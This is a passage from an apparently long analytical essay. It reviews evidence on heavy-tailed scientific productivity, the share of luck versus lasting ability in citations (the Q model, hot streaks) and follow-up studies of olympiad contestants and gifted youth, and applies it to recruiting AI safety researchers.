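Small elite groups also help distinguish a power law from a log-normal. Under a power law, people above a high cut-off differ proportionally as much as people above a low one, whereas under a log-normal they become more alike as the cut-off rises. *Lotka and the distribution of scientific productivity* examines winners of the Israel Prize, a national award, and finds that a few published far more than the others, in line with Lotka's law. This is only weak evidence for a power law, because the judges presumably didn't choose winners by counting papers. If the pattern is general, even a small, carefully chosen cohort of researchers will contain a few who far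 outproduce the rest.

AI safety has only a few thousand researchers, so its own records can reveal little about how much better its best researcher would be if the field recruited 100 times as many people. Daniel and Todd make a similar point about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and had between 1,000 and 10,000 members when they wrote. They argue that even perfect measurements of every member would reveal little about a one-in-a-million member.

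### The dispute about ordinary jobs

Personnel psychologists disagree about whether heavy tails are common outside science too. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that individual performance often follows a power law rather than the long-assumed bell curve. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied that "large departures from normality are in many cases an artifact of measurement". Their thin-tailed examples include the average time call-centre employees spend on a call and the points basketball players score per minute on court.

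The basketball example shows how both sides could be right about the same people. Coaches give good scorers more minutes, so total points should be more unequal than points per minute. The totals show where a club's points come from, but a coach deciding whom to play needs the rate. Similarly, total results in AI safety show how concentrated progress has been, but selectors awarding fellowships need to know what people would achieve with the same opportunities. Daniel and Todd observe that much of the dispute is about how to define performance, with one side measuring behaviour and the other results.

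They give little weight to either side's statistics. Beck and colleagues compared the bell curve only with the exponential distribution, partly because their software often failed to fit a power law. The exponential distribution isn't heavy-tailed by Daniel and Todd's definition. In a later paper, Aguinis and colleagues (2016) fitted power laws without trying log-normals, although some of their graphs look log-normal.

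The evidence for thin tails in simple jobs has a similar weakness, because it comes from a review by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), who seem to have assumed a bell curve without checking the tails. For complex jobs such as physician, they reported that output had a standard deviation of 47.5% of the average. The top 1% of physicians would then produce 2.3% of all output under a bell curve and 3.0% under a log-normal distribution. Either way, output varies less among physicians than among scientists, at least when scientists' output is measured by papers and citations.

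### What citations measure

Citations may be so unequal partly because success brings more success. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, a form of cumulative advantage he called the Matthew effect. The credit then brings them money, posts and collaborators. According to DBK Group, grants from BBSRC, Britain's public funder of biological research, at one time closely followed the same inverse-square rule as papers. The most prolific scientists may therefore also have had the most funding.

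Allison and Stewart (1974) argued that cumulative advantage should make scientists of the same age more unequal as they get older. But Kwiek and Roszka note that the theory can't explain why the youngest scientists already differ so much. Some researchers therefore add a "sacred spark", an ability or drive that a few people have from the beginning. Kwiek and Roszka's own results fit either account. They find that the most productive 10% differ from other scientists mainly in how much they publish in top journals, which could mean that their papers are better or that a good reputation helps papers get accepted.

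*One look at the rating of scientific publications and corresponding toy-model* (Klebanov, 2017) shows that citations can have a heavy tail even if all scientists are equally able. In the model, the more citations a paper has, the more likely it is to get another. If a paper with one citation has a 1/2 chance of never getting another, a paper with ten has a 1/20 chance. With these numbers, one cited paper in 18 would collect more than 100 citations and one in 180 more than 10,000.

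Real papers do much worse than that, so the example exaggerates the effect, but some such effect is plausible. Klebanov cites work by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who traced how misprints spread from one reference list to another and concluded that authors copy most citations without reading the cited paper. The model also shows why citation totals can't establish whether a field has an elite or its scientists are equally able. If the chance that a journal rejects a paper varies from author to author, the equations for equally able scientists become identical to those for a field with an elite.

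*Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) used nearly 20 million papers to check whether citations between countries matched the similarity of their abstracts. Increasingly, scientists cited leading countries more than others that did similar research. *The growing divide in scientific attention* (Information Matters, 2025) describes a study in which the most prominent authors cited one another four to five times as heavily as chance would predict, while authors at the margins cited one another 10% less than chance would predict. Prominent authors may cite one another because they work on the same important questions, so this pattern is weaker evidence of bias than the comparison of countries with similar research.

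Cumulative advantage matters for recruitment because attention is limited. If a few people become prominent mainly because others cite whoever is already prominent, ten times as many recruits would compete for about the same number of prominent positions, and the field would not make more discoveries.

Large teams complicate the count further. When ten people write a paper that gets 100 citations, the usual method credits each of them with 100, while fractional counting gives them ten each. This difference has grown over the past century. *Productivity of a scientist* reports that the number of papers per scientist has fallen while the number each scientist signs has stayed about the same, which implies that papers now have more authors. Nielsen and Andersen calculated citation shares by both methods. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of them suggests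 that larger teams may have helped concentrate citations but says nobody has established the link.

*Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) goes further and weights citations by each author's estimated contribution. In its psychology data, this lowers the counts of the 400 highest-ranked authors by about 25% to 30%, and the reduction shrinks towards 5% for lower-ranked authors. The usual count therefore seems to exaggerate the lead of the most prolific authors. Fractional counting can err in the other direction, because it gives the person who had the central idea no more credit than someone who ran a single test.

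### Why real differences may still be large

Popularity and team size explain only part of the heavy tail. 80,000 Hours lists other causes, including complex, autonomous work and output that can spread without limit. A cook has to make each meal anew, but any number of people can use a proof or an experimental method without further work from its inventor, so a slightly better method may replace all the others.

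Paper counts partly support this reply. They are unequal too, even though copied references don't inflate them. In the model of long careers, they are less unequal than citations, with the top 1% of scientists accounting for 4.0% of papers and 7.2% of citations. But a scientist with a large grant and many assistants can sign more papers, so even these counts partly reflect past success. The evidence is good enough to conclude that scientists' contributions differ a lot, but too weak to determine whether the best contribute three times or 30 times as much as the typical scientist.

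### Impact in alignment research

Citations are a poorer guide to impact in alignment than in physics. An influential argument may first appear as a forum post that researchers discuss and link to but never cite in a journal. A training method may change every model a company releases and remain unpublished. Daniel and Todd suggest studying other records, such as votes on forum posts, but votes partly reflect popularity. None of these measures shows whether the work made AI safer. For example, a paper on controlling models could get most of its citations from people who use it to make models more capable.

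Citations can overstate or understate how concentrated real contributions are. Copied references and prominent names make them look more concentrated than they are. But if one company adopts a safety method for all its models, the benefit may be more concentrated than any citation count could show. A programme that judged its former fellows by publications would miss this work, and might wrongly conclude that its most useful fellow had achieved nothing.

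Even then, crediting one person with the method may be a mistake. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that results come from many people's actions and that nobody can sensibly divide the credit among them. Engineers had to make the method work, managers had to approve it and earlier researchers had supplied the ideas behind it. Its author later softened some of the essay's conclusions, and the essay accepts that comparing what two specific actions would add can still be useful. That comparison is what matters for recruitment, because a programme needs to know how much more progress there would be if it admitted one more person, not what share of the field's progress belongs to each researcher.

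## How much of a scientist's success is lasting ability and how much is luck

Searching widely for exceptional researchers helps only to the extent that researchers differ in lasting ways. In the best-known model of scientific careers, luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation in papers' citations, and a lasting personal factor, Q, accounts for the rest. Citation totals therefore exaggerate the lasting differences between scientists.

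### The timing of the most-cited paper

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) selected the 2,887 physicists with long and steady careers from the 236,884 who had published in the *Physical Review* journals since 1893. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years from other papers in those journals, then looked at where each physicist's most-cited paper fell in the sequence of their papers.

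A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they published. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won his for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their top paper within 20 years of their first. But when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers, the overall timing of top papers stayed the same. The timing therefore reflects how many papers physicists write at each stage of their careers, not how good those papers are.

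Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. They also found it in six other disciplines, from economics to neuroscience, and among people who published alone as well as in teams. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms it in several samples of scientists but reports an exception in the 11 years around tenure at American-style universities.

The rule concerns only the order of papers within a career. A physicist whose papers all do well and one whose papers all do badly can both have their best paper at a random point, so the rule doesn't show how much physicists differ in how well their papers do.

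### From luck alone to the Q model

Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which physicists differed only in how many papers they wrote, and every paper's citations came from the same distribution. This model reproduced the random timing, but it gave the wrong relationship between the number of papers physicists wrote and the citations of their top paper. It also couldn't explain why physicists whose other papers were highly cited tended to have a more highly cited top paper.

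The second failure is smaller than it first appeared. Simkin (2021) points out in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that Sinatra and colleagues drew the luck-only curve incorrectly, by averaging over the wrong variable. The corrected curve comes much closer to the data, though a model with lasting differences between scientists still fits better.

That better model has one equation:

impact = Q × p

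Here p is the potential of a project, which varies at random from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. Q is fixed for each scientist. A physicist with a Q of 4 gets twice as many citations from the same project as one with a Q of 2. A great success usually needs both a high Q and a high p, but a scientist with any Q can publish a paper that gets few citations.

Taking logarithms turns the product of luck (p) and Q into a sum, and because luck is unrelated to Q, their variances add. The fitted variances (in natural logarithms) are 0.93 for p, 0.21 for Q and 0.33 for the number of papers. Luck therefore accounts for 0.93 out of 1.14, or 82%, of the variance in the logarithm of a paper's citations. Luck at the 99th percentile multiplies a paper's citations by about 9.4 compared with the median, while a Q at the 99th percentile multiplies them by only 2.9. Luck is also unrelated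 to the number of papers, but physicists with a high Q publish somewhat more (a correlation of 0.34).

To estimate a physicist's Q, Sinatra and colleagues average the logarithms of the physicist's citation counts and subtract a constant. One famous paper hardly moves this average, so a high Q requires many well-cited papers. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. Given the fitted distribution, about one physicist in 740 would have a Q of at least 9.99. When Sinatra and colleagues divided each paper's citations by its author's Q, the physicists' very different records fell on a single curve, as the model requires.

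The "luck" term, p, covers more than chance. Forthmann (2023) explains in *Researcher capacity estimation based on the Q model* that p is whatever a person's average can't account for. This includes, for example, how well a researcher suits a particular project, which a good mentor might be able to improve.

How much luck matters also depends on how success is measured. Among physicists with 28 papers each (the median in the fitted model), luck accounts for 82% of the variance in a single paper's citations, roughly half of the variance in the top paper's citations, and only about 20% of the variance in total citations. The share is lowest for the total because good and bad luck average out over a career. Chance would largely determine who makes a breakthrough, so lasting differences between researchers matter more if AI safety depends on accumulated work than if it depends on one breakthrough.

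### What a wider search would gain

The logarithm of Q has a variance of 0.21, so its standard deviation is 0.46. By the top-share formula, the top 1% of physicists account for about 3% of all Q, and the top 10% for about 21%. Q is therefore more unequal than a bell curve of ordinary width but much less unequal than an exponential distribution, in which the top 1% would account for 5.6%.

Recruiting more people at random therefore brings a modest gain. The best of 100 people would have about 3.2 times the median Q, and the best of 1,000 about 4.5 times, which is 40% higher. If σ were 1, the best of 1,000 would have twice the Q of the best of 100.

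A career's total impact varies more than Q, because it also depends on the number of papers. Adding the variances of Q and the number of papers, and twice their covariance of 0.09, gives 0.72. The top 1% would then hold about 7% of the total, and the best of 1,000 would achieve about 1.8 times as much as the best of 100. Daniel and Todd simulated this model and got a similar share, 7.2% of citations. The number of papers contributes more to the variance than Q does. It depends partly on the person, but also on money, assistants and years in the job, which a field can change without finding anyone new.

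With as much luck as the fitted values imply, the expected best project differs by less than 2% between 1,000 people with one project each and 100 people with ten each. It matters more who gets the extra projects. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best of them to collect about 30 citations, and doubling the number of papers adds only seven. For someone with a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers collects about 250 citations, and doubling adds more than 50. On this model, a field that already knows who its strongest researchers are should help them do more before it recruits at random.

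### People who leave research early

Sinatra and colleagues studied people who had survived decades of selection for jobs and grants. Newcomers to a field probably vary more in Q. If people with a low Q tend to leave, a sample of long careers is missing many of them, so Q varies less in the sample, just as range restriction narrows the spread of application scores.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. The 2,887 physicists are 1.2% of those in the original records. Suppose they were the top 1.2% on some mixture of talent, persistence and luck, and that this mixture had a correlation of 0.5 with log Q. The variance of log Q among everyone who started would then be 0.27 instead of 0.21, and the top 1% would hold 3.5% of all Q. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance would be 0.50 and the top 1% would hold 5.2%. The lower correlation seems more realistic, since Sinatra and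 colleagues found that the success of early papers only slightly affected who stayed in research. Many of the others were also excluded because they had published elsewhere or started too recently, not because they had left physics.

Forthmann refitted the model to 20,296 scientists from many disciplines without requiring a long career. The logarithm of Q had a standard deviation of 0.68, which would give the top 1% of scientists about 5% of all Q. Part of this extra spread is artificial because Forthmann didn't adjust for some disciplines citing more than others, so a typical scientist in a field with long reference lists looks like a talented one. But only three people in the sample had published just one paper, so the sample still leaves out most of those who try research and stop.

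### Why a later study finds less luck

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2020) applied the Q model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science, and found a much smaller role for luck than in the 2016 study of physicists. It measured luck's share as the variance of p divided by the combined variance of p and Q, all in logarithms. Among the sciences the paper singles out, that share ranges from 0.517 in theoretical computer science to 0.555 in astronomy. The same calculation gives 0.82 for the physicists in the 2016 study.

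The two samples differ. Janosov and colleagues included anyone with at least ten papers and counted citations from a much wider range of journals. A looser filter lets in a greater variety of people, which may be why Q varies more in their data. In physics, the 2019 preprint by Janosov and colleagues gives it a variance of 0.38. (The preprint labels the figures as standard deviations, but they reproduce the published shares only if they are variances.)

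But the larger difference is in the variance of luck, which for physics is 0.45 in the preprint and 0.93 in the earlier paper. Including shorter careers shouldn't halve the variation among papers by the same person. Janosov and colleagues also rescaled their citation counts, but multiplying every count by a constant doesn't change the spread of their logarithms.

The most likely cause is the fitting method. Janosov and colleagues used a different algorithm from the one used in 2016, and it gave nearly the same values for jazz as for zoology papers. The preprint also has figures for psychology, which isn't among the 28 careers, and these would put luck's share at 73%. Forthmann calculated the same index with standard statistical software and got 0.77 to 0.80, close to the original result even though the sample was quite different. The original result can also be checked against the physicists'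 data without elaborate fitting. The logarithms of their citation counts vary around each physicist's own average with a standard deviation of about 0.95, and squaring that gives roughly the original variance for luck. A share of about 80% is therefore better supported than one of 55%.

| Data | Variance of Q | Variance of luck | Luck's share | Share of all Q held by the top 1% | Gain in the best Q from 1,000 draws instead of 100 |
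|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long careers in physics (Sinatra and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.93 | 82% | 3.1% | 40% |
| Many disciplines (Forthmann) | 0.46 | 1.80 | 80% | 5.0% | 60% |
| Physics, ten or more papers (Janosov and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 54% | 4.4% | 55% |

The disagreement over luck barely affects the last two columns, which depend only on how widely Q varies. On any of these estimates, recruiting ten times as many people at random would raise the best Q by roughly half.

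### Predicting a career from its first papers

Q would be most useful to selectors if they could measure it early. Sinatra and colleagues compared estimates of Q from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed no more than chance would explain. Ranking physicists by Q also put Nobel laureates nearer the top than ranking them by total citations, best paper or number of papers. Of these rankings, the one by number of papers did worst.

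Sinatra and colleagues also tested the model by forecasting the h-index, the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. They used a physicist's first 20 papers to forecast the h-index at 40 papers, and the real value fell within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of the physicists. When they used the first 50 papers to forecast the h-index at 70, this rose to 81%. If the model's margins of error were right, both figures should have been about 95%, so real careers are less predictable than the model implies. The test is also fairly easy, because the h-index at 40 papers includes the 20 papers used in the forecast.

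Sinatra and colleagues say that the error in Q drops below 10% after 20 papers, which is hard to reconcile with the variances they report. Averaging 20 papers reduces the standard deviation of luck from 0.96 to 0.22, which leaves a typical error of about 20%. Reducing the error to 10% would take more than 90 papers.

Selectors can tolerate some error if they only need to rank people. For an estimate based on n papers, the squared correlation with true Q is

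V / (V + L/n)

where V is the variance of Q and L the variance of luck. With the physicists' values, one paper gives a correlation of 0.43 with true Q, three papers give 0.64 and eight give 0.8. It takes 19 papers to reach 0.9. Forthmann's estimates are similar. He finds that six or seven papers are enough for research purposes but that decisions with high stakes, such as hiring, require 15 to 17.

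Even the correlation of 0.43 isn't available to someone reading applications, because it uses citations that build up over ten years. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes predicting a success in advance from "peeking", which means forecasting it after watching it begin. Predicting a film's takings from its opening weekend is peeking. It often works well, partly because early success attracts more success, but it doesn't help a studio decide which film to make. Similarly, estimating Q from 20 papers may help a university appoint a professor, but an applicant for a first fellowship might have one recent paper with hardly any citations.

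These results are therefore compatible with Q being stable but largely unobservable at the start of a career. If so, a programme looking for people with a high Q has to use other evidence, such as test scores or a mentor's opinion, or wait.

### Hot streaks

A scientist's best papers tend to come close together, although the Q model treats each paper as an independent draw. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and several thousand artists and film directors. Each of a scientist's three best papers fell at a random point in their career, but the best two were 1.57 times as likely to be next to each other as chance would predict.

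A small change to the model explains both facts. Liu and colleagues assumed that each scientist works at a normal level most of the time and at a higher level during one hot streak, which starts at random. The best papers mostly come from the streak, so they too can appear at any point in a career. When they fitted this model to real careers, 90% of scientists had at least one streak, and about two thirds of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted 3.7 years and took up about a fifth of a career. Scientists published no more papers than usual during a streak.

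Scientists who normally do better also do better during their streaks, although they improve slightly less. Lasting differences therefore remain, but anyone who treats Q as constant will overrate scientists in the middle of a streak and underrate those who haven't had one, compared with their long-run averages. Two excellent papers in a row may come from the same streak, which would make them weaker evidence of a high Q than two excellent papers ten years apart.

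This limits what AI safety programmes can learn from a short trial. If a streak takes up a fifth of a career, about four in five people will not be in one during any three-month fellowship. People who leave research after two or three years will probably leave before their streak begins. Keeping capable researchers in the field longer would give more of them time to have a streak, without any extra searching for recruits.

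Nobody knows what causes the streaks. Liu and colleagues mention that a scientist might stumble on a groundbreaking idea and get several papers out of it. *Team careers in science* (2024) finds that the best papers of long-lasting research teams also come close together, which fits that explanation. If good ideas produce streaks, it may be worth quickly moving people, including those with ordinary records, onto a line of research that has started to work.

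### Whether Q is ability

Q is a person's average success in getting citations, which might come from something other than ability. Simkin shows how with a simulation in which 1,000 equally able scientists publish 25 papers each. Over the next ten simulated years, authors find papers to cite mostly by copying from other reference lists, and they are more likely to copy a reference if its author already has many citations.

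In one typical run of Simkin's simulation, a single scientist wrote three of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations were independent of the author, the chance of any scientist doing this would be 0.2%, but it happened in more than half of the runs. The simulated scientists also appeared to have different Qs, distributed roughly like those of real scientists. Someone who fitted the Q model to these data would wrongly conclude that some of the simulated scientists were more talented than others.

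Simkin also looked for 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Only six were on it, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not one of them. A high Q evidently isn't the same as mathematical talent. But fewer than 1% of all mathematicians were on the list, so six out of 22 is about 29 times what chance would give. Simkin accepts that citing therefore can't be completely random.

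His simulation doesn't explain an important result, which is that Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's Q stayed about the same over a career. All the simulated papers appear at the same moment, so nobody has an early or a late career. If Q were only reputation, we would expect it to rise as citations accumulate. Copying probably inflates the differences in Q, but it would have to work in an unusual way to account for all of them. A lasting advantage that people have from the start, such as a place at a famous university, would explain the stability just as well as talent does.

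Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied this question in open-source software, where impact can be measured without citations. Using public records from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, they measured the impact of a programmer's work by how many other software packages came to depend on it. Their main analysis covers about 14,000 careers, and they repeated every calculation on a separate sample of similar size.

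The timing of the biggest success was again almost random, though it was slightly more likely to come early in a career. To see whether programmers differed in a lasting way, Ibrahim and Zaki compared works that were one step apart in a person's career, two steps apart and so on. A lasting factor makes even distant works similar in impact, while the effect of a recent success fades. The lasting factor accounted for about 25% of the variance in impact in both samples. That is close to the 18% for physicists and Forthmann's 20% to 23%, even though the field and the measure of success are different.

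Ibrahim and Zaki are less sure how much of the persistence in a career comes from the lasting factor and how much from momentum. In their main estimate, the lasting factor accounts for about a fifth. But the records of which packages depend on which have a gap of more than two years, which they filled by interpolation. When they left those years out, the lasting factor's share rose to 35% in one sample and 100% in the other.

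To test whether AI coding tools had changed the pattern, they also followed the same programmers from before 2020 to after the start of 2023. The lasting factor became slightly more important, but its importance had grown about as much in an earlier group that simply got older. The comparison included only 421 programmers, so it could have missed a moderate change, and the data stop in September 2025.

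Ibrahim and Zaki give three reasons not to read Q as ability. Sinatra and colleagues themselves say that their equations would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or institution. Experiments with artificial music markets show that popularity can diverge from quality when people see what others have chosen. Simkin has argued that Q reflects self-promotion more than the quality of the work. On GitHub, the chance that a project accepts a code contribution also varies with the contributor's apparent gender and country. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore call their lasting factor "positional advantage", a mixture of skill, visibility and place in the network.

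The distinction matters for recruitment because a field can't easily change people's talent but can change their position. If a high Q comes partly from good training, strong colleagues and an employer whose work others read, some people with a modest Q would have had a higher one elsewhere. The field could then gain by placing its current researchers better, and a wider search would help less than the spread of Q suggests, because part of that spread comes from position rather than talent.

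## What follow-up studies of gifted students and early careers show

Teenagers with outstanding results in tests or contests are far more likely than their peers to do important research as adults. Yet in sport and chess, where the records are best, most top adults were not among the early stars. Both findings can be true because early stars are rare. Follow-up studies have an advantage over citation records because they measure people before a famous employer or a large grant could have improved their results, though schooling could already have affected them.

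### Contestants at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for secondary-school students. Each country can send up to six contestants, and the maximum score is 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, recorded who earned a doctorate in mathematics, and counted each person's mathematical papers and citations up to 2015.

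About 22% of the contestants earned such a doctorate. After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. A difference of 11 points, or one standard deviation, therefore corresponded to about a third more papers and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the most predictive. All the contestants had already passed national selection, so the scores were informative even within a tiny elite.

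The gap is wider for rarer achievements. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of ten leading departments. Only about nine contestants won a Fields Medal, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. A high score may itself also help students, by raising their confidence or getting them into a better university, and Agarwal and Gaule had no direct way to test for this.

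Contestants from poorer countries produced much less mathematics than others with the same score. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in the subject than those from high-income countries, and about half as likely to earn one from a leading department. They also wrote about 29% fewer papers and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56%, but those figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which overstate large gaps when read as percentages.

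Some of these people may have done equally valuable work elsewhere, but Agarwal and Gaule looked up the medallists' jobs online and found no sign that those from poorer countries had moved into other academic subjects or prominent industry posts more often. Students with equal scores could also differ in ability if those in poorer countries trained harder for the contest, but richer countries probably offer better training. Weak local universities and a need to earn money sooner seem at least as likely to explain the gap. If contestants from all low- and middle-income countries had published at the same rate as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers.

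The contest also misses gifted people. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. Agarwal and Gaule conclude that many gifted people in poor countries never get the chance to excel as teenagers.

This is good evidence for searching in overlooked places, but not for lowering admission standards. The contestants who went on to do less had already shown that they could solve very hard problems. A fellowship that advertised in their countries and paid for travel could recruit them without relaxing its standards.

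Some students who are offered a place might not use it. In a randomised trial of an advanced olympiad course, Gaule and co-authors found that roughly half of the students who received a place hardly took part. Students who engaged fully gained 0.66 standard deviations in learning, but students' initial characteristics explained only about 10% of the variation in engagement. Programmes may therefore have to let people start before knowing who will make use of a place.

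### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth follows Americans who did exceptionally well by the age of 13 on the SAT, a university entrance test designed for 17- and 18-year-olds. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability for their age. More than 25 years after the test, the top quarter of this group were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific publication, a patent or a very high income. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population.

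Lubinski and Benbow therefore reject the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. They argue that earlier researchers missed the differences because they used tests too easy to separate the most able people, or looked at outcomes that too many participants achieved. Similar differences remained when studies compared people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing.

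Researchers have also followed 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44% held a doctorate, compared with 2% of the general population, according to Vanderbilt University (2014). About 15% had a patent, compared with 1% of the population, and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. In a separate sample of 259 equally high scorers from a programme at Duke University, 37% had a doctorate, 9% had a patent and 4.3% had tenure at such a university.

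These are large effects, but tenure rates rise slowly with ability. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* reports that 4.1% of two lower-scoring groups from the same study had tenure at a major research university. The top scorers had a much rarer level of ability, but their rate was less than double that, though they were about a decade younger when researchers counted. Many of them had gone into law, medicine or business. Test scores at 13 are better at predicting who could do research than who will choose to, and applicants to a research fellowship have already made at least part of that choice.

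A programme that tests only mathematical and verbal reasoning could overlook people who would be good at building things. Researchers gave 563 participants the SAT and a test of spatial ability, then followed them to age 48. By then 160 had published or patented something. Their SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which of four kinds of creative work they had produced, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18%. Participants with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability.

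### Why most top adults were not early stars

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 data sets covering 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, music, chess and other work. It concludes that nearly 90% of early and adult top performers are different people. In sport, 82% of teenagers who compete at international junior level never reach the equivalent senior level, and 72% of senior internationals had not competed internationally as juniors. In chess, the world's ten best players under 14 and ten best adults are also mostly different people.

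The 90% figure makes the two groups sound more separate than they are. Güllich and colleagues calculate the overlap by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. If half of the early stars became adult stars, and half of the adult stars had been early ones, this method would still count two thirds of them as different people. A difference in group size inflates the figure further. By this measure, children in the top 1% of cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people, but the figure would have been 80% even if every one of those children had become a top earner.

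Early stars can be far more likely than their peers to excel as adults and still make up a minority of top adults. Güllich and colleagues report that the odds of reaching a senior international championship are 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other young athletes. To see how this could arise, suppose a country has 100,000 young athletes, of whom 900 compete internationally as juniors. If 18% of those 900 reach a senior championship, they supply 162 senior internationals. If about 0.44% of the other 99,100 do, they supply 438.

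A junior international in this example is 41 times as likely to succeed as another young athlete (the odds ratio is 49). Yet 73% of the 600 senior internationals were not junior internationals, because young athletes who don't reach that level are so much more numerous. The same data could therefore seem to show that early selection works or that it fails, depending on whether someone reported only the first figure or only the second.

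If early and adult performance both followed bell curves, their correlation would need to be about 0.67 to produce these numbers. That is a high validity for any selection method, yet nearly 90% of early and adult stars can still be different people. We can use the same model to estimate where the other 438 senior internationals would have ranked as juniors.

| Rank as a junior | Athletes | Later senior internationals | Athletes per senior international |
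|---|---|---|---|
| Junior internationals | 900 | 162 | 6 |
| Rest of the top 5% | 4,100 | 215 | 19 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 223 | 426 |

An academy with 900 places should take the junior internationals. If it had 5,000 places, it would add athletes with a much lower success rate, but those athletes would include more future internationals than the first 900. Among everyone else, about one in 426 would become an international. The example therefore supports searching well beyond the obvious stars, but gives little reason to admit people at random. More than a third of the eventual internationals ranked below the top 5% as juniors, so making a single early decision final could exclude many of them.

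The same reasoning explains a well-known failure of early testing. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following 1,528 children, most of them chosen for very high IQs. None won a Nobel Prize, but two children he tested and rejected did. One was William Shockley, who later counted the papers of scientists at Bell Laboratories. The other was the physicist Luis Alvarez, who took the test at about age ten, according to Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*.

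Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold...*, simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates and found that he was unlikely to pick either future laureate, mostly because laureates are so rare and his cut-off was so high. If a test admits 1% of children, and those children are 20 times as likely as the rest to win a Nobel Prize, it still has about a 69% chance of missing both of two future laureates. Terman's two misses are therefore weak evidence against IQ tests, but they are a good reason not to assume that someone who is rejected won't succeed later.

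The forum post *Why the tails come apart* gives a simpler example. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but don't play in the NBA, because height is only one of the things that matter in basketball.

### Whether a slow start is a good sign

Güllich and colleagues also claim that, among people already close to the top, those who went furthest tended to have done worse when they were young. In their comparison of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, the laureates' early work ranked lower in citations. Chess players who reached the world's top three as adults had been rated 62 points lower at 14, on average, than those who peaked between fourth and tenth. Güllich and colleagues conclude that early top performance is not a sensible criterion for choosing young people with the greatest long-term potential.

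That advice is hard to reconcile with their own finding that junior internationals have 49 times the odds of succeeding. The comparison of laureates with nominees includes only people who had already become eminent, but a programme chooses among applicants, most of whom never will. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a critic, Michel Nivard, who calls the negative link among the elite "the mechanical consequence of selection".

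Selection could produce the reversal. Suppose early and peak performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all scientists, and nominators judge by the sum of the two. The weaker a scientist's early record, the bigger the discovery they then need to be nominated. Among the top 1% on the combined score, the correlation becomes about −0.55. Nominees with slow starts would therefore tend to have made bigger discoveries, even though slow starters among scientists in general tend to make smaller ones.

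Güllich and colleagues considered two other statistical explanations, range restriction and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme when measured again. They correctly rejected both because neither would make the link negative, but the nomination example shows that another kind of selection can make it negative. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and records from chess and athletics to show that such patterns depend heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

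Selection explains the reversal in chess less well. The chess rankings depend only on adult results, and selecting on those alone would shrink a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.18 but not reverse it. However, the comparison covers only 24 players, so the reversal could easily be chance.

The same doubts apply to the review's finding that Nobel laureates had worked or trained in more fields, inside and outside science, than winners of national awards. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations, which would put the average laureate above about 72% of the other winners. Güllich and colleagues also cite later research that found hot streaks tended to follow several years of more varied work. Breadth may help people find the subject that suits them best, or it may be another trait that looks useful only among people who have already succeeded. The evidence is strong enough that a programme shouldn't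 penalise an applicant for years in another field, but too weak to justify awarding points for them.

### How far early research careers predict later ones

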